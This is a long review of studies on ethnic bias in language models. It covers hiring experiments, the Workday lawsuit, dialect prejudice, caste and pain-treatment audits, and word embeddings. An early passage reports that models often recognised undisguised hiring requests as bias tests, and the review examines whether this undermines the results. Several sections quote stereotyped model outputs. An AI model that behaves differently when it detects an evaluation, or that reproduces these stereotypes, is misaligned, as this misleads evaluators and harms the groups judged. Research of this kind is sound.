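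In the most obvious version of the test, four applications were identical except for names from four ethnic groups. The models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked all four equal, and described the request as a bias test just as often, when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. These results therefore don't establish that the models were hiding a preference. Equal ranks are also the correct answer for identical applications, so this version of the test can't show whether a preference exists.

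The researchers therefore based their ranking results on a disguised version, in which the four applications differed in quality. Each ethnic group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Without being asked, models identified these as bias tests only 2% of the time. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question, the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for similar requests with no ethnic contrast. Listing "a test of fairness" as an answer evidently made models more likely to choose it.

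None of the open answers for single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used, mentioned a bias test. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although the two studies used different instructions and mostly different models.

One of Vohra and Ravikiran's follow-up tests shows how easily a matched experiment can go wrong. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. The cause was a scheduling error that had put more of the weaker applications under Black names. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

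### More groups and stronger cues

Keita and colleagues gave models much stronger cues than a name. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, for men and women from six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Experiments on human employers have documented discrimination against Arab applicants, but studies of language models rarely include them.

Each version had a name with "Mr", "Mrs" or "Ms", a pair of pronouns and a clause about the applicant's affiliations, which for some groups also mentioned a language. The researchers also added gender-stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, read every version twice, once playing an ordinary recruiter and once playing a senior expert with fairness training. They estimated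 a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

All five models gave men higher average salary estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The results for ethnicity depended on the model. Comparing every pair of the six ethnic groups, separately for men and women, gives 30 comparisons. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of them, GPT-4o-mini in 17, DeepSeek in 16, Mistral in 5 and Llama in none. On average, Asian versions ranked highest and White and Native American versions lowest, but the models agreed only moderately on the order.

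One likely reason is that the models did not always identify the intended group. In a separate check, they correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American versions only 48% of the time and White versions only 8%. Otherwise, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing "Black" and "White" versions therefore often meant comparing an applicant the model identified as Black with one whose ethnicity it could not identify. The image model CLIP showed a similar pattern with white faces.

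The clauses differed in more than ethnicity. For example, the White clause mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring, which some models may have treated as qualifications. Knowing a language could also be useful in some jobs.

The gender results were consistent partly because of the study's design. Pronouns and titles made every applicant's gender explicit, and stereotyped words reinforced it. To separate these influences, the researchers rewrote 300 résumés so that some men's names appeared with female-coded words and some women's names with male-coded words. Male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. The researchers added no similar words for ethnic groups, so the ethnic comparisons had no such influence pushing every model in the same direction.

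### Résumé summaries and names outside the United States

A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read only a model's summary of each one, so a biased summary could hurt an applicant even if the model never recommends rejecting anyone. The evidence on ethnic bias in these summaries is limited. Keita and colleagues cite work by Seshadri and others, who changed names and background activities on résumés and examined the resulting summaries. Their edits unrelated to identity also changed the results. If a model writes a different summary for Hodan than for Emily, the difference is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers also know how much summaries vary for other reasons.

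In the short recommendations that Keita and colleagues collected, models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness. This mostly reflected stereotyped words already on the résumés. When those words were held constant, changing the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect on only one of 16 measures. A model that faithfully summarises a human reference letter containing stereotypes would probably pass them on too.

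Most name experiments on language models use names and groups from the United States. Of the experiments from Singapore, Australia and Germany described earlier, only the German one used names, and it examined how models write résumés, not how they judge them. If post-training caused the American reversal, it may have had less effect for groups that developers had less reason to consider. The lower rankings of Malay and Indian applicants in Singapore are consistent with this, although that experiment's different cues and tasks could also explain them.

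### Why the results disagree

A model's date explains only part of the disagreement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues, who used more than 360,000 randomised résumés to test models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models date from 2024, yet they gave Black men lower scores while favouring Black women. Such effects can cancel out if a study combines men and women. For example, if a model favours Black women by 3 points and penalises Black men by 3 points, a study with equal numbers of each will find no overall racial gap. Gao and colleagues compared applicants of the same gender within each pair, but reported one racial gap for men and women together.

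Another problem is that names also signal class. A name that is common among Black Americans may suggest a poorer family or less educated parents as well as ethnicity. Keita and colleagues add that names can convey citizenship. If a model marks down "Lakisha", an experiment that changes only the name can't show whether the model reacted to ethnicity or to apparent poverty. The effect on the applicant is the same either way, and a court might still call it indirect discrimination. But the distinction matters to developers who want to correct the model and to researchers who get different results with another list of names. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their 40 names can't separate the effects of ethnicity and class.

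Ratings and rankings can also lead to different results. If a model slightly favors Emily over Hodan, it may still give both a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, which hides the difference. In a ranking without ties, it would have to put one of them first. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a forced choice between identical applications has to depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the list. Their results therefore do not rule out that some of the reversal in the charity test came from forced rankings. Forced rankings are still partly realistic, because an employer with one vacancy also has to choose somebody.

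The context given to a model may matter most. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2024 study by An and others found that models favoured White over Hispanic applicants when writing hiring-decision emails, and that acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the instructions. Keita and colleagues also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants, even with simple instructions against bias. That is four times the largest gap in the study by Gao and colleagues, which gave models little more than a job title and a company name.

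The wording of the advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of advertisements for the same jobs. In each pair, one version welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small open models acted as recruiters and rated how well each job suited a candidate. The exclusive wording sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

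This result is hard to interpret, partly because the profiles stated each candidate's race outright, which job applications rarely do, and a further test identified these labels as the main cause of the effect. The models also had to judge whether the job suited the candidate. A model could give a Black candidate a low score because it associates Black people with lower ability, or because it predicts from the advertisement that the employer would treat the candidate badly. Either way, a service that recommends jobs might never show the candidate the advertisement.

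Some hiring software doesn't ask a model for a decision but uses embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers, to measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 test by Wilson and Caliskan in which such models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Results for chatbots may be poor evidence about these systems. Models can also react to cues other than names, including the dialect in which a person writes.

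### The case against Workday

The largest legal test of hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that companies use to manage job applications. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. The plaintiffs argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on his résumé, could have acted as a proxy for his race.

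The court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The case continues on the theory of "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to proceed in July 2024, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

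Three more plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the claims have grown. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes where the case stood after a June 2026 ruling. The last column adds later developments.

| Group allegedly disadvantaged | Law | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Federal civil rights law; California law | Plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class |
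| Women | Federal civil rights law; California law | The same |
| Disabled applicants | Federal disability law | The same |
| Applicants over 40 | Federal age discrimination law; California law | More than 15,000 people have joined; Workday wants them to sue separately |
| Asian American applicants | Federal civil rights law | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add the claim |

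The Asian American claim failed on procedure, and the court has not decided whether the software disadvantages Asian applicants or anyone else. The age claim has advanced the furthest. According to HR Dive, Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age law covers job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July ruling that refused Workday an immediate appeal.

Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it says that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race, and that it tests its products rigorously. Leaving out race is no defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. The Dutch student grant score did not consider origin either, yet it discriminated indirectly.

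Workday's other arguments are more serious. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two documents that Workday filed on 10 November. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which compare applications with a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim.

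It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. According to figures that Columbus' BIN 1230 takes from the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Rejection would therefore be the usual outcome at both kinds of employer even if the features did put Black applicants at a disadvantage. For the same reason, Mobley's rejections alone can't show that the software caused them.

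The court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. That hearing will not settle whether the software discriminates.

### Evidence on hiring tools in use

Most of the data that could answer the question exists, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling that allowed Workday to withhold the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected that data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no right to demand them from the customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for these records.

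The law firm that published this account advises other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. This is sensible for a defendant, but it lets a company publicly mention its testing while nobody outside can check the results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues that found vendors' claims about reducing bias were often unsubstantiated.

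Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, refers to a December 2025 state comptroller's audit that criticised the city's enforcement. Mills also reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

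A bias audit based on selection rates measures something different from a name experiment. If a tool recommends 50 of 200 Black applicants and 240 of 800 White applicants, the selection rates are 25% and 30%. The first is 83% of the second, just above the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. The audit does not show why the rates differ. Black applicants may have had less relevant experience, or the tool may have undervalued the experience they had. The same tool could pass a name experiment perfectly if, for example, it deletes names before scoring.

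Human review offers limited protection. Workday emphasises that recruiters make the decisions, but in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, cited by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The figure may be lower in practice, because some participants may have agreed with a recommendation for their own reasons and real recruiters have more at stake.

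### From a model to a product

A language model is at most one part of a hiring product. According to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advertisement and the applicant's documents, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer then decides how to use those labels, and might read every application or only the strong matches.

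Bias could enter at any of these stages. If the software fails to recognise a skill that Hodan gained at a Somali community organisation, it may rate her "fair" and rate Emily, who gained the same skill at a better-known employer, "strong". Swapping their names would not reveal this. Testing the underlying model would also miss any bias that the product learns from its users. The plaintiffs allege that one Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

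Conversely, a model that favours some names in an experiment may do no such harm in a product that never shows it a name.

Another difference is scale, since many employers can use the same program. Suppose ten employers each reject 80% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they all rely on one program that gives the same result every time, the chance is 80%. Real decisions should be less uniform than this, because Workday's customers set up its features differently and a skills match depends on the job. But an experiment that measures only the average gap between two names would miss this problem, because the gap can be the same whether employers decide independently or share a program.

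A better test would compare employers before and after they switched on a feature. If Black applicants' chances fell relative to White applicants' at the 112 employers that switched it on, but not at the nearly 500 that didn't, the feature would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need the applicants' ethnicity, or an estimate based on surname and address, and the date each employer switched on the feature. They would also have to rule out other changes at the same time, such as a new recruiter or a different kind of vacancy.

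## Experiments on stereotypes in language model text

A model that treats job applicants equally may still stereotype people when it writes stories, describes strangers or gives advice. Researchers test for this either by naming a group or by using an indirect cue to ethnicity, such as a dialect or a first name. The two kinds of test have often given opposite results.

### Naming the group

Early tests named the group in the prompt. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. They gave it the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence. When they asked it to complete analogies, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Adding positive adjectives to the prompt cut the share of violent continuations to 20%, which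 was still higher than for other religious groups.

Later chat models produced politer text. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people from different groups, then looked for words that were much more common in descriptions of one group than of the default. Linguists call the default "unmarked", and in American English it is usually white and male. The words that set minorities apart were often complimentary, so a search for insults would have missed them, but they presented these people as exotic or defined them by their culture. The models' descriptions also contained more racial stereotypes than human-written descriptions from the same prompts.

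Tests that name groups now often find little bias. One widely used set of questions, BBQ, describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which one committed a crime, without giving the information needed to answer. An unbiased model should reply that it can't tell. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on such tests, and models largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements. GPT-4 is now old, but chatbots from 2026 have failed simpler tests, including one that used only a short search query.

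### The same meaning in two dialects

African American English is a dialect that developed among the descendants of enslaved African Americans and has its own grammar. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 paper on software that detects emotions, points out that not all Black Americans use it and that some of its users aren't Black. A model that judges people by this dialect will therefore sometimes misjudge their ethnicity as well as their character.

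Sociolinguists have long studied judgements about speakers with the "matched guise" technique, in which listeners rate speakers of two languages or dialects without being told who they are. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and never mentioned race. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

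They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective. For the translated pairs, the score of an adjective is:

association = average of log(probability after the African American English tweet ÷ probability after its translation)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after the first version of a tweet and 0.4% after the second, that pair contributes the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. A positive average over all the pairs means that the model associates laziness with the dialect. Because only the ratio matters, probabilities of 0.006% and 0.004% would contribute the same amount, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would often call anyone lazy.

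The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans to pick the traits that best described various ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models added "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive", but not the positive traits that people had chosen, such as "musical" and "loyal". On a scale from −2 to 2, the models' top adjectives were less favourable than those in any of the human studies.

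The comparison with the 1930s studies is striking but imperfect, because the people in those studies described a group by name, whereas the models responded to tweets. Showing the same tweets to people today would be a fairer comparison, and their responses might also show negative stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors adequately explained the results. They tested this with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors. Features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future or "ain't" as a negative, each evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

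### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The researchers then asked the models to match the writers of the tweets to 84 occupations. The occupations least associated with African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a university degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Jobs the models associated more strongly with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

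In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In one, the models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. In the other, they had to sentence a person who had committed murder to life imprisonment or death.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 11% |
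| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 21% |

The conviction gap appeared in every model family tested, and the death sentence gap appeared in all but T5. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. But a tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of guilt in either dialect, so the models should have treated both versions alike. A caseworker's software might make a similar judgment if it read Hodan's messages to the benefits office as well as her form.

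### Why stated opinions differ from dialect judgements

When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models explicitly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the study trained with human feedback, produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". This form of post-training adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers.

The researchers examined the effect of this training by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not received it. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

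| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect, race not named | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is statistically significant and the second is not. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to what developers look for. Open racism is easy to recognise, so developers filter it from training texts and raters mark it down. Few people think to check whether a model respects speakers of African American English as much as people who express the same thoughts in standard grammar, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach it to do so. The favourable answers a model gives when discussing race are therefore poor evidence of how it judges people.

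The explanation is plausible, though it relies on one pair of models that may have differed in ways other than human feedback. Increasing model size did not solve the problem either. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less prejudice when race was named, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect's speakers.

### Dialect experiments since 2025

Later work supports the finding about dialect more clearly than the finding about favourable opinions. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same method to models trained with human feedback, and all of them gave African Americans unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. Such training evidently does not guarantee favourable answers, so the contrast in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may depend on how their developer carried it out.

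The format of the question also affects bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally and Smerdon, 2026) compared tweets with the same intent in the two dialects. Models showed more bias when they judged both versions together than when they judged each one alone, and labelling the dialects made the bias worse. Developers may have taught models to be careful when a prompt names a race but not when it names a dialect, which would reconcile this result with the favourable answers about African Americans.

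A preference for standard grammar can also appear without any judgement of character. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the beginning of a real tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of them assigned a higher probability to the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six favoured standard continuations even after text in African American English. Someone who uses such a model to finish a message may find that the message no longer sounds like them, which is a milder harm than a false accusation.

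Companies and researchers also use models to label large numbers of texts, for example as toxic or angry. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested this use with 35 pairs of texts that had the same content in the two dialects. It collected 144,402 responses from 19 models and concluded that stereotypes affect this labeling too. A moderation system that relied on such labels could remove a harmless post because of its grammar.

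Haq and Saldías studied how models respond to speakers of a dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the instruction was in either non-standard dialect. Answers to instructions in those dialects were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, and less sanitised.

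Users who wrote in African American English got more direct answers than users who said they were Black. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models react to words such as "Black" more than to the content of a request. However, they wrote only one instruction for each dialect, and the African American English one began with "Yo" and asked for "a quick lil'" answer. Its informal tone, rather than the ethnicity it suggested, may have made the models more compliant.

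### Word association tests

A psychologist can look for associations that people won't admit to by timing how quickly they pair words with groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this idea for eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave a model two names or group labels and a list of words, and told it to write one of the two after each word. The score combines the two groups' results:

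bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

Suppose the list has eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. A model gives Emily six pleasant words and one unpleasant one, and Hodan two pleasant and seven unpleasant. The score is 6/7 + 7/9 − 1, or 0.63. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means the model sorted every word according to the stereotype.

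According to Haq and Saldías, the models showed significant bias in all four areas tested, most severely for race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to score worse than smaller ones, as in the dialect study. When Bai and colleagues also had the models assign people to roles, the models tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with names common among white Americans for supervisory positions.

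One objection to the test is that it allows no neutral answer. Nothing connects Hodan or Emily with any of the words, so a model that has to choose may fall back on a stereotype that it would never apply to a real application. Psychologists also dispute how well the human version of the test predicts behaviour. Bai and colleagues reply that a model's word associations helped predict the roles it assigned. This is good evidence that the associations are meaningful, but the role test also forced the model to divide two people between two jobs. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed newer models to rank applicants equally, they found no clear ethnic gap.

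The result of a bias test can also depend on which cue signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites two relevant studies. Bhetwal and colleagues found consistent name bias in 300,000 fill-in-the-blank answers from six models. Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and sometimes in opposite directions. A word association test therefore can't replace an examination of a model's decisions, though it gives researchers a reason to conduct one.

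### German dialects, caste and Arab names

Most of these experiments concern Black and white Americans. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. Every model they evaluated associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the same associations appeared in decisions about the speakers. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect, which is consistent with Kondapally and Smerdon's finding on labels. A Bavarian accent does not generally indicate a minority background, so some of the prejudice against dialects probably concerns class and education rather than ethnicity.

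Caste is a harder test of post-training because developers in the United States have had less reason to think about it. In 2025 MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* reported a test in which GPT-5 was asked to complete 105 sentences by choosing between two castes. It chose the stereotypical answer in 80 of them (76%), for example by identifying a sewage cleaner as a Dalit, a member of the castes once treated as "untouchable". The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 hardly ever refused. GPT-5's greater willingness to answer does not necessarily mean it was more prejudiced, but users still received its stereotypical answers.

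This test, like the word association test, forces a choice, whereas writing stories gives a model much more freedom. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as weddings in India, and compared the characters with census figures. The model overrepresented dominant castes and religions by a wide margin, even when the prompt encouraged diversity. A test that counts only insults would miss this kind of bias.

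Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found in *Having Beer after Prayer?* that language models writing stories linked characters with Arab names to poverty and tradition more often than they did characters with Western names.

### Being "alone with an Algerian"

*Is AI racist?* (The Brussels Times, November 2026) mentions AI assistants that offer safety advice just because a user says they are with an Algerian or Lebanese person. It names no test. The Algerian example almost certainly comes from an August 2026 episode involving AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google displays above its search results. The Lebanese example is harder to trace. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), which describes the same episode, doesn't mention it.

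A Reddit user noticed the pattern first. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported their own searches in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", Google's AI summary advised users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services. On 23 August, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing two nationalities, and the story spread through the French media.

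| Companion named in the search | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Italian | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| Algerian | If you feel in danger, call the police or text the emergency number |
| Briton | Make a cup of tea |
| Somali | Could advise calling the police |
| Haitian | Origin makes no difference to being with another person |

The phrase "I'm alone with" may itself suggest fear, so an answer that mentions safety is not necessarily biased. The Italian answer mentioned it too. The evidence of stereotyping is the difference between the answers. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the search engine researcher Mitra (2026) reproduced a harmful answer for a Muslim but not for a Christian or a Hindu. Mitra adds that other users reported harmful answers for other religions, and that results probably vary by place,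 time and user. The model may also pick at random among several likely answers.

Google made a similar point in its defence. In a post on X quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, it agreed that the results were not what they should be, but said that the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". That could be true even if some groups got warnings far more often than others. Only repeated searches for each group, from the same place and at the same time, would show whether they did.

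By 26 August the same searches produced different answers, according to Hajdari. Islam Channel reports that one answer now described being alone with a Muslim as completely normal and safe. As with Google's blocking of words in its photo app, correcting one kind of search doesn't show that the model has lost the association.

The French news site Next extended the test to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, Saliou (2026) found that all three tended to favour Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also treated "gitans", a French word for some Roma, as dangerous from the outset. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, while the other two needed a direct question. This is the clearest recent evidence about Roma, though it comes from a newsroom's own test. It suggests that chatbots that are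 polite about one minority may not be polite about another.

### Pain treatment

American doctors treat pain less often in patients from ethnic minorities than in white patients, and Young and Matthews cite research that points to one cause. In one sample, half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on medical texts could have learned the same pattern. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did recommend different treatment depending on patients' race and gender.

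In November 2026, Young and Matthews published a much larger audit. Their first study gave four open models six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case was repeated with a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, with identity either stated outright or suggested only by a name. The second study used 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by clinicians. Young and Matthews compared every other patient with a white man who had the same illness.

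Neither study found a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, which was 1,386 in the second study. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A few differences remained when the researchers corrected each model's results separately, and these favoured Black patients. Using names exposed no bias that the explicit labels had hidden, although the researchers had predicted it would.

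The result is weaker for opioids, the strongest painkillers. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended them, which would matter a great deal to patients. The researchers also used one prompt format and, in the six cases they wrote themselves, only two names per group. They did not test patients who described their pain in African American English, so the audit doesn't contradict the dialect experiments.

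Its other finding, that the choice of system affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did, may be more useful to a hospital. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, though differences in software and prompt format may explain part of that range.

The audit also measured how often models changed their answers when given the same request again, which many medical studies neglect. Young and Matthews cite one such study, in which adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions. In another study they cite, six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the same request. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if a model changes 18% of its answers on repetition and 20% when the patient's race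 changes, race can account for only a small part of the changes.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used real ChatGPT requests to study how often ordinary users encounter stereotypes, which invented prompts can't show. They resubmitted the requests with different user names, typical of men or women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. Another language model then compared the answers, so the researchers could study private conversations without reading them all.

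The quality of the answers did not differ between groups. When the name changed an answer, the change reflected a harmful stereotype in fewer than 1% of cases. These stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. A low rate can still affect many people. If one answer in 10,000 contained a stereotype, there would be 100,000 such answers in a billion.

The evidence for this reassuring result is stronger for gender than for ethnicity, because the model that compared the answers agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones. The study also varied only the user's name, so it would not detect prejudice against someone the user asks about, like the Algerian in the search query, or against a user who writes in a dialect.

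## Where the associations arise inside language models

When a search assistant recommends the police to someone who is alone with an Algerian, it learned that association somewhere, and later training did not stop it from affecting the answer. Researchers have studied the raw training text, post-training, and the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and answering it.

### From neighbouring words to geometry

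A program can learn what words have in common by counting the words that appear near them. This is easiest to see in word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a fixed list of numbers. Suppose a program counts only two neighbours, "holiday" and "police", in an invented collection of text:

| Word | Times near "holiday" | Times near "police" |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 40 | 30 |
| Hodan | 30 | 40 |
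| joy | 50 | 0 |
| fear | 0 | 50 |

Each row gives the coordinates of an arrow on a graph. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Emily" has a cosine of 0.8 with "joy" and 0.6 with "fear", while "Hodan" has 0.6 with "joy" and 0.8 with "fear". The program therefore places "Hodan" closer to "fear" than to "joy", even if no sentence in the collection mentions "Hodan" and "fear" together.

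Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this geometry into the word embedding association test in 2017. The test needs two sets of names and two sets of other words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones:

association of a name = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

effect size = (average association of first set of names − average association of second set) ÷ standard deviation across all the names

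In the example, Emily's association is 0.2 and Hodan's is −0.2. Suppose the first set also contains Megan and the second Ayaan, both with an association of 0.1. The sets' averages are 0.15 and −0.05, and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.15, so the effect size is 1.33 out of a maximum of 2.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to existing embeddings that represent each word as 300 numbers and were trained on about 840 billion words from the web. Names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. For the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's job application experiment, the effect size was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words.

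These embeddings were learned only from text, so the associations must have come from it, but the test can't identify which passages produced them. The embeddings also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. The geometry of the embeddings doesn't distinguish facts like this from prejudices.

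The effect sizes look like those from psychologists' tests of human associations but measure something different. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same work, likens the result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which cannot show how the writers differ.

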